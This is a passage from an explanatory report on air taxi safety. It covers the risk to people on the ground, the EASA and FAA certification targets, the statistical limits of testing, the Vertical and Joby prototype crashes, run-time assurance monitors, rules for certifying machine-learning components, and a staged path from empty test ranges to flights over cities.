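| Office district at noon | 20,000 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Office district at 3 a.m., nearly everyone indoors | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Crowd leaving a stadium | 50,000 | 0.5 | 50 |

A few minutes over a crowded area can account for most of a trip's risk to people on the ground. A flight that follows the river for 15 minutes and crosses the office district at noon for 5 minutes averages about 3 casualties per 10 million hours, the same as the city average. The 5 minutes over the offices account for 97% of the flight's expected casualties.

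The number of casualties also grows with the fleet. At the city-average rate, a new service flying 50,000 hours a year would cause one casualty on the ground about every 67 years, and a fleet flying 2 million hours a year would cause one every 20 months. Wisk has projected 14 million flights a year within five years of certification, according to The Air Current. If each flight lasted 20 minutes, the same rate would mean about 1.4 casualties a year.

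Nobody knows these inputs well for air taxis. An aircraft that slides or burns might affect 2,000 square metres instead of 200, which would multiply the result by ten. The crash rate may also start high and fall later. Feary shows in *A First Look at the Evolution of Flight Crew Requirements* that new generations of aircraft have tended to have more accidents at first, because some unanticipated problems appear only in service.

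The formula also leaves out parts that fall from an aircraft that doesn't crash. Suppose an air taxi sheds a part once every 100,000 hours, and each part hits an area of 2 square metres, with a 50% chance of injuring anyone there. Over the average city, falling parts would add 0.5 casualties per 10 million hours, a sixth of the risk from crashes.

### How contingency management changes the result

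Contingency management affects two of the four factors. One is the crash rate, which is itself a product:

crashes per flight hour = contingencies per flight hour × chance that a contingency ends in a crash

The rate of one crash per million hours used above comes from one contingency per 10,000 hours, with one in 100 ending in a crash. Good software lowers the chance of a crash. If it can't prevent one, it may still control where the aircraft comes down, and so how many people are in the impact area.

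Some failures make the aircraft uncontrollable, so software cannot steer it away from people. Suppose that 20 of every 100 crashes follow a complete loss of control, like the one that destroyed Joby's prototype in 2022. Also suppose that a contingency manager prevents half of the other 80 and guides the remaining 40 to places with a tenth as many people. Casualties over the average city would then fall from 3 to about 0.7 per 10 million hours, and uncontrollable crashes would cause five-sixths of those that remain. Better planning after a failure would not reduce the casualties from uncontrollable crashes. The manufacturer would have to make such failures rarer, or the operating company would have to fly over fewer people.

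### When a forced landing endangers someone else

The choice of emergency landing site also determines who is in danger. The safest site for passengers is usually open, flat and firm. In a city, that often means a park, a playing field or a wide street, where people are outdoors and unprotected.

Suppose an air taxi carrying four people loses power and can reach either a river or a park lawn where two people are in its path. The probabilities are illustrative.

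| Site | Expected deaths aboard | Expected deaths on the ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park lawn | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 1.0 |
| River | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Landing on the lawn halves the danger to the passengers but creates a greater danger for two people who had no part in the flight. Software would select the lawn if it protected only the people aboard, and the river if it counted everyone equally.

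An operating company has a reason to favour its customers over people on the ground, and a pilot on board also has their own life to protect. A remote pilot doesn't share the passengers' danger and might choose differently.

### EASA's two categories

EASA protects people on the ground mainly by requiring that an air taxi can still reach a proper landing site after almost any failure. Its *Special Condition for small-category VTOL-capable aircraft* (2024) divides aircraft into two categories.

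An Enhanced aircraft must be capable of continued safe flight and landing. EASA defines this as controlled flight and a landing at a vertiport, possibly using emergency procedures, without exceptional piloting skill or strength. A Basic aircraft only has to be capable of a controlled emergency landing, which may be away from a vertiport and may damage the aircraft.

Manufacturers must certify an aircraft as Enhanced if it will carry passengers commercially or fly over a congested area, meaning one used substantially for homes, business or recreation. A private owner flying alone over a city therefore needs an Enhanced aircraft. That owner has accepted the risk, so the requirement makes sense mainly as protection for the people below. AIN's *EASA Proposes eVTOL Certification Means of Compliance* (2020) described the category similarly.

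Under EASA's guidance, an Enhanced aircraft must be able to continue safely after any failure, or combination of failures, not classed as catastrophic. Engineers find the worst of these failures for each aspect of performance. For example, a battery fault might reduce range the most, while a motor fault might have the greatest effect on climb. The company needs this information to plan diversion vertiports before takeoff, and the aircraft must still have an adequate energy reserve after the failure. A contingency manager can then choose among sites already checked.

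EASA also wants procedures for continued safe flight and landing that injure neither the occupants nor people on the ground. For a controlled emergency landing, it mentions only the occupants. This omission matters less for Basic aircraft, which have to stay away from congested areas. But manufacturers may publish procedures for controlled emergency landings after catastrophic failures of Enhanced aircraft, which fly over cities. The guidance doesn't settle whether those aircraft should land on the lawn or in the river.

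In 2024 EASA raised the weight limit for both categories from 3,175 to 5,700 kilograms, partly so that manufacturers could fit larger batteries. A larger battery can let an aircraft reach more landing sites, but a heavier aircraft can do more damage if it crashes.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA also has two levels of performance, but it lets manufacturers choose between them. Its *Type Certification—Powered-lift* (2025) covers battery-powered aircraft with up to six passenger seats. After a serious loss of thrust, an aircraft at the "essential" level must remain controllable but may be unable to climb, and the FAA assumes an unscheduled landing. An aircraft at the "increased" level must be able to climb clear of obstacles and fly level to its destination, a diversion site or its departure point.

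"Increased performance" is close to EASA's "continued safe flight and landing". The FAA (2024) made increased performance optional in its criteria for Joby's aircraft. Its 2025 guidance also made increased performance independent of whether an aircraft carries passengers, according to FLYING's *FAA Releases Powered-Lift Certification Guidance*.

At either level, the aircraft must be able to make a controlled emergency landing if it no longer has enough power for continued safe flight. The Air Current points out that spare motors do not help once the battery is empty. The aircraft can land by gliding, by an equivalent method, or by autorotation, in which air flowing up through an unpowered rotor keeps the blades turning. The pilot must be able to choose where to touch down, and the design must reasonably protect the occupants.

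The Air Current reports that the FAA is also prepared to accept some critical parts. These are components that manufacturers design, build and maintain so carefully that they generally do not fail. If one does fail, people on the ground may have no other protection.

### One in a billion or one in 100 million

EASA and the FAA both require catastrophic failures, those likely to destroy the aircraft and kill several people, to be "extremely improbable", but they set different limits. EASA allows each type of catastrophic failure in an Enhanced aircraft at most once per billion flight hours. Before the FAA finished its current policy, The Air Current reported that the agency was holding aircraft like Joby's to once per 100 million flight hours.

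The one-in-a-billion figure comes from large airplanes in the 1970s, which had about four accidents per million flight hours. The Air Current sets out the reasoning:

1. System failures caused an assumed 10% of the accidents, or four per 10 million hours.
2. New aircraft should do better, so the target for all system failures together became one per 10 million hours.
3. An airliner has an assumed 100 types of catastrophic failure, so each can have one-hundredth of that total, or one per billion hours.

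The FAA used similar reasoning for small single-engine airplanes. These airplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours, and the agency assumed only 10 types of catastrophic failure, which gave a target of one per million hours for each type. The two targets therefore differ because of past accident rates and rough guesses about complexity, not because of a calculation of how much risk people on the ground should accept.

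The casualty formula can convert the targets into ground risk. Suppose an air taxi has 100 types of catastrophic failure, each occurring exactly as often as the target allows and each leading to a crash. It would crash once per million hours under the FAA's figure and once per 10 million under EASA's. A fleet flying 2 million hours a year over the average city would then cause 0.6 casualties a year on the ground under the FAA's figure and 0.06 under EASA's.

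The difference is this large only if system failures cause nearly all crashes. If weather, collisions and poor decisions add another crash per million hours, meeting EASA's stricter figure reduces the total from 2 to 1.1 per million, a drop of 45% instead of 90%.

The FAA considered moving closer to EASA in its *Draft Policy Statement Regarding Safety Continuum for Powered-Lift* (2024), which would have made requirements stricter for aircraft that carry passengers for hire. Many commenters objected that this broke with existing practice. The final 2026 policy has four levels that depend only on weight and the number of passenger seats, according to The Air Current. An aircraft's level therefore doesn't depend on whether it flies over water or housing.

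### Helicopters and single-engine airplanes over cities

US operating rules require every aircraft, except during takeoff and landing, to fly high enough that an emergency landing after an engine failure would not create undue danger for people or property on the ground. Over congested areas, airplanes must also stay at least 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle within 2,000 feet, but helicopters may fly lower. A single-engine airplane can legally cross a city if it could glide to a suitable landing place, though the pilot has some room to judge what counts as "undue" danger.

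US and European regulators differ most over helicopters. Single-engine models certified to between one failure per million hours and one per 100 million can carry paying passengers over most US cities, according to The Air Current. In Europe, only multi-engine helicopters certified to one failure per billion hours can typically fly over congested areas. These cost more, so fewer people use them. Europe also prohibited commercial flights by single-engine turboprops at night or in cloud until 2017.

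Each regulator's target for air taxis largely follows its existing rules for helicopters. It would be hard for the FAA to justify requiring eVTOLs to be far safer than single-engine helicopters, or for EASA to justify a looser standard than it sets for helicopters.

### Ground-risk classes for drones

Drone regulators start by assessing the risk to people on the ground. European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. Under SORA, each flight gets a ground-risk class based on the drone's size and speed and on population density. The table gives some of the classes in version 2.5, published in 2024, before any reduction for safety measures.

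| People per km² | Drone up to 3 m across and 35 m/s | Drone up to 20 m across and 120 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 to 50 | 4 | 6 |
| 50 to 500 | 5 | 7 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 6 | 8 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 7 | 9 |

Each tenfold increase in population density adds one class, so the table works much like the casualty formula on a logarithmic scale. A company can lower its class, for example by flying when few people are outdoors or by fitting a parachute. If the class is still above 7, the flight is too risky for SORA and the drone generally needs certification.

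SORA does not apply to aircraft carrying people, but an empty drone 12 metres across, about the size of an air taxi, would start in class 9 over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre. Population density also determines the limits in the FAA's proposed Part 108 and in EHang's Chinese approval.

### Helicopters, airliners or a fixed limit

Supporters of a helicopter-like standard argue that overly strict requirements can make flying more dangerous. The Air Current gives an example from 2001, when the FAA applied the one-in-a-billion target to misleading flight instruments in small helicopters. Certifying single-engine helicopters to fly in cloud became too expensive, so more of them flew only in good visibility. Critics later blamed this for a culture in which pilots pushed on into bad weather, lost sight of the ground and crashed. The FAA relaxed the target in 2017. The example is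 persuasive for equipment such as envelope protection, which helps a pilot avoid a common accident, but weaker for a flight computer that the aircraft can't fly without.

Supporters of the airliner standard, at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, cite the number of flights that companies plan. Wisk, Airbus and Volocopter have all backed this standard for air taxis over cities. Established manufacturers can afford the cost of meeting it better than start-ups can, so the choice of standard affects who reaches the market.

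Opponents reply that regulators would ground an aircraft type after one or two crashes, and that a few air taxi crashes would kill far fewer people than the loss of one 150-seat airliner. That is a fair point about total deaths, but an air taxi also carries fewer people. If both aircraft posed the same risk to people on the ground per flight hour, an air taxi with four passengers would create about 37 times as much of that risk for each passenger carried as an airliner with 150.

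Either standard allows total casualties to rise with traffic. A fixed annual limit would prevent this. Suppose a city permits 0.1 expected casualties on the ground per year. A fleet flying 50,000 hours a year could have 20 expected casualties per 10 million hours, but one flying 2 million hours a year could have only 0.5. Companies would have to become safer as they grew, and the city would have to decide how to divide the limit among them.

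### People who did not choose the risk

Unlike passengers, people on the ground can't decline the risk, and most of them don't get a trip in return for it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones, though what people accept doesn't establish what is fair. Later researchers attributed much of the difference to other features of a risk, such as how much people dread it.

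The risk to each resident also matters. Suppose 500 flights a day pass over a neighbourhood at 180 kilometres per hour, with one crash per million flight hours, and any wreckage falls within a strip 200 metres wide. With the original impact area and chance of injury, a person who never left the strip would have about a 1 in 3 million chance of being injured each year. Near a vertiport, aircraft might fly at a fifth of that speed and crash four times as often per hour, which would raise the yearly chance to about 1 in 160,000.

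Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death as the most an industry should impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Even if every injury were fatal, the risk to the person under the cruise route would be below both figures, and the risk to the person near the vertiport would be between them. A passenger who took 400 twenty-minute trips a year would have about a 1 in 7,500 annual chance of being in a crash.

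A stricter limit on risk to bystanders is easiest to defend in route planning, where moving a flight path or avoiding a school at the end of the day may add only a few minutes to a trip. The limit should apply to each resident's risk as well as the total, because sending every flight over the same thinly populated district reduces overall casualties but leaves a few people with all the risk.

In an emergency, giving bystanders extra protection can increase the total number of deaths. Suppose each of the four people aboard had a 30% chance of dying in a river landing, instead of 20%. Expected deaths would then be 1.2 for the river and 1.0 for the lawn, including 0.6 on the ground, so software that counts everyone equally would choose the lawn. If it counted each death on the ground twice, the lawn would score 1.6 and the software would choose the river, adding 0.2 expected deaths. Designers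 have to set the weight given to deaths on the ground before the aircraft flies, and regulators should require them to disclose it.

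## Showing that the automation works

Every estimate of the risk to people on the ground depends on a crash rate, and nobody has measured that rate for a new air taxi. Before the aircraft can carry paying passengers, the manufacturer has to persuade the regulator that catastrophic failures will be extremely rare. For aircraft that fly over cities, EASA's limit is one per billion flight hours for each type of failure.

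### Why test flights cannot show one failure in a billion hours

If a failure occurs at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT). Engineers can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject is given by:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ T

To bring λ down to one in a billion, the aircraft would have to fly 3 billion hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need more than 3,400 years. One failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. US airlines flew an average of 17.6 million hours a year from 2010 to 2021, according to *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System* by Prinzel, Krois and colleagues. Even they would need about 170 years to fly 3 billion hours.

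Flight hours can support weaker claims. Prinzel and colleagues put the fatal accident rate of US commuter and on-demand flights, which include charters and air ambulances, at 0.179 per 100,000 hours in 2021. Showing that air taxis are safer than that would take 1.7 million flight hours without a fatal accident, or 11 years for a hundred aircraft each flying 1,500 hours a year. Showing that they are safer than commuter and on-demand flights were in 2009, an unusually good year, would take 4.3 million hours.

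### Counting contingencies instead of hours

An automatic contingency manager is needed only when something goes wrong, so engineers can test it far more often than it would act in service. The share of contingencies it may get wrong is:

allowed failures per contingency = target rate ÷ contingency rate

For example, if contingencies arise once in 100,000 hours and the target is one catastrophe in a billion hours, the manager can fail at most once in 10,000 contingencies. By the same statistical reasoning as before, it must handle about 30,000 trials in a row without failing. If each simulated trial lasts five minutes, 100 computers running at normal speed can finish in about a day.

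The number of trials needed depends on the contingency rate, which is also uncertain. If a fleet has ten contingencies in its first million hours, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17 per million. The manager could then fail only once in 17,000 contingencies, and engineers would need 51,000 trials. One failure during the original 30,000 trials would raise the number needed from 30,000 to about 47,000, provided the engineers did not change the software. If they fixed the fault, they would have to explain why successes with the earlier version still count.

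The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Engineers might run 300 different scenarios 100 times each, varying the wind slightly each time. If the wind hardly affects the outcome, they have 300 independent trials instead of 30,000, and can claim only that the manager fails in fewer than one contingency in 100.

The realism of the trials matters even more. Suppose 1% of the contingencies in service are of a kind that nobody simulated, and the manager mishandles half of them. It will fail in one contingency in 200, which is 50 times the allowance, and running more of the same trials would never reveal it. The trials must also start before the fault, with no hint to the software that one is coming, so that they test detection and diagnosis too.

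A manager can also cause a crash when nothing was wrong, for example by diverting to a bad site after a false alarm. Trials that all begin with a fault don't measure this risk, so the manufacturer also has to test long stretches of normal flight.

### What each kind of evidence adds

Because no single method covers all these gaps, manufacturers combine several.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it can miss |
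|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A list of failures, their causes and their combined effects | Failures nobody thought of; causes shared by several parts |
| Software assurance | Confidence that the code meets its requirements | Wrong or missing requirements |
| Fault injection | The response of the actual hardware and software to deliberate faults | Faults that nobody injects |
| Simulation | Thousands of combinations of fault, place and weather | Errors in the model of the aircraft or the wind |
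| Flight test | Measurements that confirm or correct the model | Rare events |
| Service data | Actual frequencies, and surprises | Anything that has not happened yet |

Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, the amount of assurance work depends on how harmful a failure would be. At the strictest level, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test, and check that the tests exercise every decision in the code. This catches many programming errors, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate, such as one failure in 10,000 contingencies. It also gives little protection against a bad requirement. For example, the MCAS software on the 737 MAX largely did what Boeing had specified.

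Engineers can run many more trials in simulation than in flight, so they use flight tests to check whether the simulator is accurate. If the simulator assumes that a vertical landing takes 9 kWh and test flights use 10 kWh, every trial overstated the aircraft's spare energy by 1 kWh. Engineers then have to correct the model and repeat the trials in which the aircraft had little energy left.

Data from aircraft in service can disprove assumptions that seemed safe. Feary notes that after a series of accidents, airlines went back to teaching pilots how to recover from extreme attitudes, even in aircraft with envelope protection, which should have made that skill obsolete. Near misses are useful because they are much more common than accidents. Prinzel and colleagues cite reports of at least 46 in the United States in July 2023 alone.

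Before an air taxi company relies on a contingency manager, it can run the software in the background on piloted flights, without controlling the aircraft, so that engineers can compare its choices with the pilot's. A fleet flying 2 million hours a year would have about 20 contingencies a year at the rate assumed above. That is far too few to measure the manager's reliability, but engineers can check whether the simulator had included anything like each one. If it had included all 20, it could still be leaving out as many as 14% of contingencies. Bringing that figure below 1% would take 299 contingencies, or 15 years.

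### What two test crashes revealed

On 9 August 2023, a prototype from the British company Vertical Aerospace crashed at Cotswold Airport in England during an in-flight fault-injection test with nobody on board. According to the BBC's *Adhesive bonding failure caused aircraft crash, report finds*, the aircraft had taken off normally and its remote pilot had shut down one motor, as the test plan required.

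Then a second, unplanned fault occurred when a propeller blade came off at a height of 30 feet. The AAIB (2024), Britain's air accident investigator, found that the glue between the blade's outer sheath and its spar had failed. The unbalanced propeller broke the pylon that held it, which damaged wiring and cut the thrust of two more motors. The aircraft had now lost thrust from four of its eight motors. The AAIB says the flight control system kept the aircraft level, but it came down too fast and hit the ground.

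In the crash, one broken blade stopped two of the other six motors. A simple hazard analysis based on independent motor failures would make this sequence look almost impossible. If each motor fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that two of those six stop within an hour of the blade failure is about 1 in 7 million.

Vertical's own investigation produced 36 improvements to its products and processes, according to Revolution.aero's *Manufacturing defect caused blade release in Vertical prototype crash, says AAIB*. The company was already changing to a blade from another supplier that could not fail in this way, and it withdrew the old blades from flight. A different propeller failure could still damage the same wires, so the layout of the wiring matters as well.

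Joby's 2022 crash happened in a similar way but at a much higher speed. AIN's *NTSB Confirms Propeller Failure Caused Crash of Joby's eVTOL Prototype* (2024) reports that investigators also found a flaw in a link in the mechanism that tilts the propellers. After the first blade broke, four more came off the same propeller, according to FlightGlobal, and several motors separated from the aircraft. Joby says it has applied the lessons to its later prototypes.

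In both cases damage spread between parts that designers would like to treat as separate. Switching a motor off by command, as Vertical's pilot did, tests the loss of thrust but not the damage a disintegrating propeller can do. A manufacturer that tests only clean shutdowns will overestimate how often its aircraft survives failures.

The crashes are a good argument for making the first risky tests over empty ground with nobody on board. They are not evidence of how well a person can rescue an eVTOL. Vertical's remote pilot had more than 4,300 flying hours, though only 3 on this aircraft, and could have done very little from 30 feet.

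### Run-time assurance

Engineers can avoid some of the work of verifying complex software if a simpler program can stop it from doing harm. This is called run-time assurance, and ASTM F3269, a standard practice from the standards body ASTM International, describes how to build it for aircraft. The process repeats many times a second:

1. The complex software, such as a learned route planner, proposes a command.
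2. A separate check confirms that the sensor data are recent and plausible.
3. A monitor predicts where the command would take the aircraft, and whether the aircraft could still stay within a safety limit from there.
4. If it could, a switch passes the command to the flight controls.
5. If it couldn't, the switch blocks the command and gives control to a simple recovery function, which might level the aircraft, slow it down or make it climb.
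6. The complex software gets control back only when the aircraft is well inside the limit. Without this margin, control could flip back and forth.

The checks, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function need the most rigorous verification. The complex software needs less because the monitor can block its worst commands. Auto GCAS applies the same idea to F-16 pilots, taking control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

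The difficult part is deciding when the monitor should step in. Suppose an air taxi flying on its rotors approaches an area it must not enter. The monitor has to act when the remaining distance falls to:

trigger distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + position error

At 30 metres per second, with a delay of 1 second, braking of 3 metres per second squared and a position error of up to 10 metres, the trigger distance is 30 + 150 + 10 = 190 metres.

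A monitor that overestimates the aircraft's braking acts too late. If a failed motor reduces the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs 265 metres to stop and may overshoot the boundary by 75 metres. The designer could make the monitor always assume this longer distance, but it would then interrupt some safe flights by healthy aircraft. The designer could instead give the monitor a live estimate of what the damaged aircraft can do, but this makes the monitor more complex, and the method only works if the monitor is simple enough to verify.

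A false trip is dangerous too. If a position error makes the aircraft seem closer to the boundary than it is, the recovery function may stop it in a hover. With the illustrative figures used earlier, hovering for 30 seconds takes 6 kWh, two-thirds of the energy for a vertical landing. If the monitor trips falsely once in 1,000 hours and one false trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, false trips alone cause one crash per 100 million hours, which is ten times EASA's limit for a single type of failure.

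The monitor also needs its own sensors. Suppose the planner generates a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 100,000 such commands. One then gets through every billion hours. But if one dangerous command in 100 results from a false position that the monitor also uses, about one gets through every million hours.

Run-time assurance works best when safety depends on a clear limit, such as a minimum speed or a boundary on a map. It is much less useful for comparing options. A monitor can verify that a landing site is within reach, but it can't easily determine whether a vertiport by a river is safer than a rooftop. Some situations also have no safe recovery to switch to, such as hovering above a blocked pad with an almost empty battery.

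The magazine Aerospace America reports that Anna Dietrich, the certification consultant, sees promise in a related design, in which a simple, mature core flies the aircraft home if the advanced software fails. This would suit an air taxi on a few fixed routes, where the core would need data on only a handful of landing sites.

### Why learned components are harder to certify

Conventional software assurance traces each requirement to particular lines of code. A neural network that detects people on a landing pad has no line of code for recognizing a person. Its behaviour comes from the combined effect of millions of numbers set during training. A single picture may run every line of the program, so the usual check that tests have covered all the code provides very little assurance.

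Engineers also have to examine the data. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. If the training and test data include no pictures of a pad in snow, the network might score 99.99% and still be useless when it snows. Retraining it with such pictures could create new errors elsewhere, so test results apply only to the version tested. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, which describes the work of the agency's chief adviser on machine learning, acknowledges that traditional design assurance isn't enough for such systems.

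Some companies avoid the problem by using conventional algorithms instead of AI. Reliable Robotics automates its Cessna Caravan with algorithms that its engineers can explain to a regulator. The company's Brandon Suarez told the panel on which Dietrich spoke that certifying AI is "basically a non-starter for a startup company" because there are no standards to follow.

Dietrich suggested to the same panel that regulators might certify automated flight managers through training and experience, as they do pilots, whose decisions can't be traced to a line of code either. The comparison has some force, and she is right that the industry has never agreed on how reliable pilots should be. But people tend to generalize in familiar ways, so an examiner can assume that a candidate who lands well in rain will also recognize a landing pad in snow. Software may not generalize the same way. Its weaknesses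 are also shared by every aircraft in a fleet, while a pilot's affect only one aircraft at a time.

### Rules for learned components in December 2026

European rules are the most advanced, but they are still drafts. EASA divides AI systems into levels by how much they leave to the human. At Level 1 the software assists a person, and at Level 2 it can act on its own under human oversight. At Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A contingency manager that an operator can veto would probably belong to Level 2. If it also has to land the aircraft after a lost link, it comes close to Level 3.

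In November 2025 EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI that cover the first two of these levels, partly to meet the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March, and in September EASA still had to respond to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

Level 3 has only a draft concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June. It also covers reinforcement learning for the first time. Manufacturers do not always have to wait for the final rules, because EASA already applies its first two concept papers to individual projects through special conditions.

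SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, to be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027, so an accepted method for contingency managers trained that way will probably take longer.

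One of the seven principles in the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety is to work within existing aviation processes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviews methods for testing machine-learning software and reports uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence.

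*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) works through an example of a machine-learning system that lines an aircraft up with a runway and must meet the strictest assurance level. It bases the safety argument on "overarching properties" instead of a fixed list of tasks. In essence, the manufacturer argues that it specified the right behaviour, that the system does what it specified, and that anything else the system does is harmless. The last claim is the hardest to support for a neural network, because nobody can list everything else the network might do. The report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

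A company that wants a certificate in the next year or two would do best to keep learned software out of functions whose failure could be catastrophic, or to protect those functions with run-time assurance.

### Testing the operator

If a safety case relies on a person to step in, the manufacturer has to test that person as seriously as the software. EASA warned the September conference that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advised regulators to ask whether that person can realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal operations.

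To show with 95% confidence that operators rescue at least nine in ten flights, the manufacturer needs 29 successful tests in a row, or 299 if the claim is 99 in 100. Each test needs a different operator, because a test can fully surprise each person only once. In the studies that Hooey and colleagues pooled, pilots noticed later unexpected events more often than the first.

The operators in a failure test should be the least capable people the rules would allow to fly, meaning those who barely passed the course and are almost due for a refresher, not company test pilots. They should get no warning and should be doing their normal work, such as calming a passenger or watching two other aircraft. All the alerts that the failure would set off should sound together, which Boeing's tests of MCAS left out. The test should count as a success only if the aircraft lands safely.

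Feary gives some idea of what to test. He took an airline's list of 2,463 crew tasks and removed those that a simpler electric air taxi would not need, which left 1,456. Tasks that involve moving the controls fell by 45%, but those that involve reasoning and problem solving fell by only 31%. These counts don't show how difficult or important each task is, but reasoning and problem solving make up a larger share of the remaining tasks, so tests of control handling alone would miss much of the job.

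Tests with ordinary contingencies can also exaggerate how much the operator adds, because the cases that the software gets wrong are likely to confuse people too. Suppose operators could safely handle nine out of ten contingencies in general, but only half of those that the software gets wrong. Adding an operator would then halve the number of crashes instead of cutting it by 90%. The fairest test uses cases in which the software has already failed in simulation.

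An operator can also make things worse. If operators wrongly veto a good plan in one contingency in 1,000, and a tenth of those flights crash, the crashes use up the entire allowance of one failure in 10,000. A company whose safety case gives no credit to the operator still has to test for wrongful vetoes, unless it removes the veto.

Recruiting 299 novices for a simulator test costs much less than certifying a flight computer, though companies may object to the expense. A company can reduce the number of novices by claiming less reliability for the operator and more for the software.

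### What the US pilot program can prove

An executive order of June 2025 created the FAA's eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, which pairs aircraft companies with state and local governments. The FAA plans to use the teams' findings to write rules for this kind of flying, according to AIN.

The program can measure common events well. If 50 of 1,000 flights leave late because of a technical fault, the true share is probably between 4% and 6.5%, which is precise enough to plan a timetable. The flights can also show how long charging takes, how much noise people hear and whether procedures with controllers work. AIN reports that Joby developed the routes and procedures for a flight to Orlando's airport during two years of simulations with the FAA, NASA and local controllers. Actual flights are the obvious way to check them.

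Beta's flights can't establish much about rare failures. By the end of October, its runway airplanes had made 14 flights in the Tampa and Orlando regions, covering nearly 700 nautical miles, or about seven hours of flying at an average of 100 knots. Even if nothing failed in those seven hours, failures could still average one every two and a half hours.

A larger program would have the same difficulty. If all eight projects together flew 10,000 hours, and contingencies arose once in 100,000 hours, there would be a 90% chance that the program would end without one. Every flight could succeed without testing how the aircraft, the software or the pilot responds to a serious failure.

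The flights are also easier than regular service. Companies can pick the day and the crew, and many of the aircraft are not eVTOLs. The S4 that Joby flew over downtown Tampa in October was at least a conforming prototype, meaning Joby built it to the design it wants to certify. Its flights are therefore better evidence about the final product than an early prototype's would be.

The FAA could get more from the program by asking every team to record the same things, especially each alert and each time a pilot corrected the automation. Feary cites an airline safety audit in which crews intervened on about 30% of flights, though nobody knows how many of those interventions mattered. Similar records for air taxis would show which corrections the software must be able to make before a company can cut training.

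### From empty land to cities

The casualty formula offers a way to match the evidence to the number of people below. Take the same illustrative impact area and chance of injury as before, and the same limit of 3 expected casualties on the ground per 10 million hours. After T hours without a crash, the crash rate is below 3 ÷ T with 95% confidence, and the aircraft may fly over areas with up to:

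people per km² = T ÷ 600

The table turns this into a sequence that ends with lightly trained operators over a city. The hours are cumulative.

| Where | Flights | Criterion for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Empty test range | Nobody on board; engineers inject faults | 3,000 hours without an unplanned crash; faults end as the simulator predicted |
| Farmland and water, up to 5 people per km² | Cargo, with a remote pilot | 30,000 crash-free hours; engineers have explained every unplanned alert |
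| Villages, up to 50 per km² | Passengers and an experienced pilot; contingency manager runs in the background | 300,000 crash-free hours; the manager chose a safe response in every actual contingency |
| Suburbs, up to 500 per km² | The manager acts and the pilot can veto | 3 million crash-free hours; no pilot had to rescue the aircraft from the manager |
| City, 5,000 per km² | The same, still with experienced pilots | No failures in surprise tests of 299 operators with the shortest permitted training |

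A company with 100 aircraft flying 1,500 hours a year each could reach 30,000 hours in under three months and 300,000 in two years. Reaching 3 million would take 20 years, with few suburban passengers to pay for the flights. No regulator has ever required this of an airliner. In practice, the regulator would have to accept analysis, fault injection and simulation as part of the evidence. If these convinced the regulator that the crash rate was a tenth of what the flight hours alone could show, the company could move to the city after 300,000 hours. Companies and regulators will probably disagree about how much credit to give this evidence, which is a matter of judgement.

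Flight hours over farmland are also imperfect evidence of how the automation will perform in a city, with its gusts and weaker satellite signals. Experts at a series of workshops concluded that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020, *Assured Autonomy*). A company could prepare by flying over parts of the city when few people are below, such as along a river or across a harbour early on a Sunday morning.

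US rules do not require this sequence. Once Joby or Archer has a type certificate and the necessary approvals, it can start flying over a city with a qualified pilot on board. This shortcut would be reasonable because piloted flights over cities could provide the flight hours that suburban flights can't. But the resulting crash rate would measure the safety of the aircraft and pilot together. Before cutting the pilot's training, the company would still have to find out on how many of those flights the pilot had prevented a crash.

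A company should also change only one thing at a time. If it moves to a denser district and shortens its training course in the same month, it won't know which change caused a rise in close calls. Feary expects that even fully automated aircraft will need a human to handle unforeseen situations until there is enough data to do without one.

Aircraft should be able to move down the table as well as up. A crash would raise the number of hours the company needs to support the same claim from 30,000 to about 47,000. A major change to the contingency manager should also send the aircraft back a step until engineers have shown which of the earlier evidence still applies.

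## Trust among operators, passengers and people below

Even when a company has good evidence that its automation is safe, operators may override it at the wrong moment, passengers may refuse to board, and residents may oppose the route. People can also trust an aircraft long before anyone has shown that it is safe.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) uses this definition.

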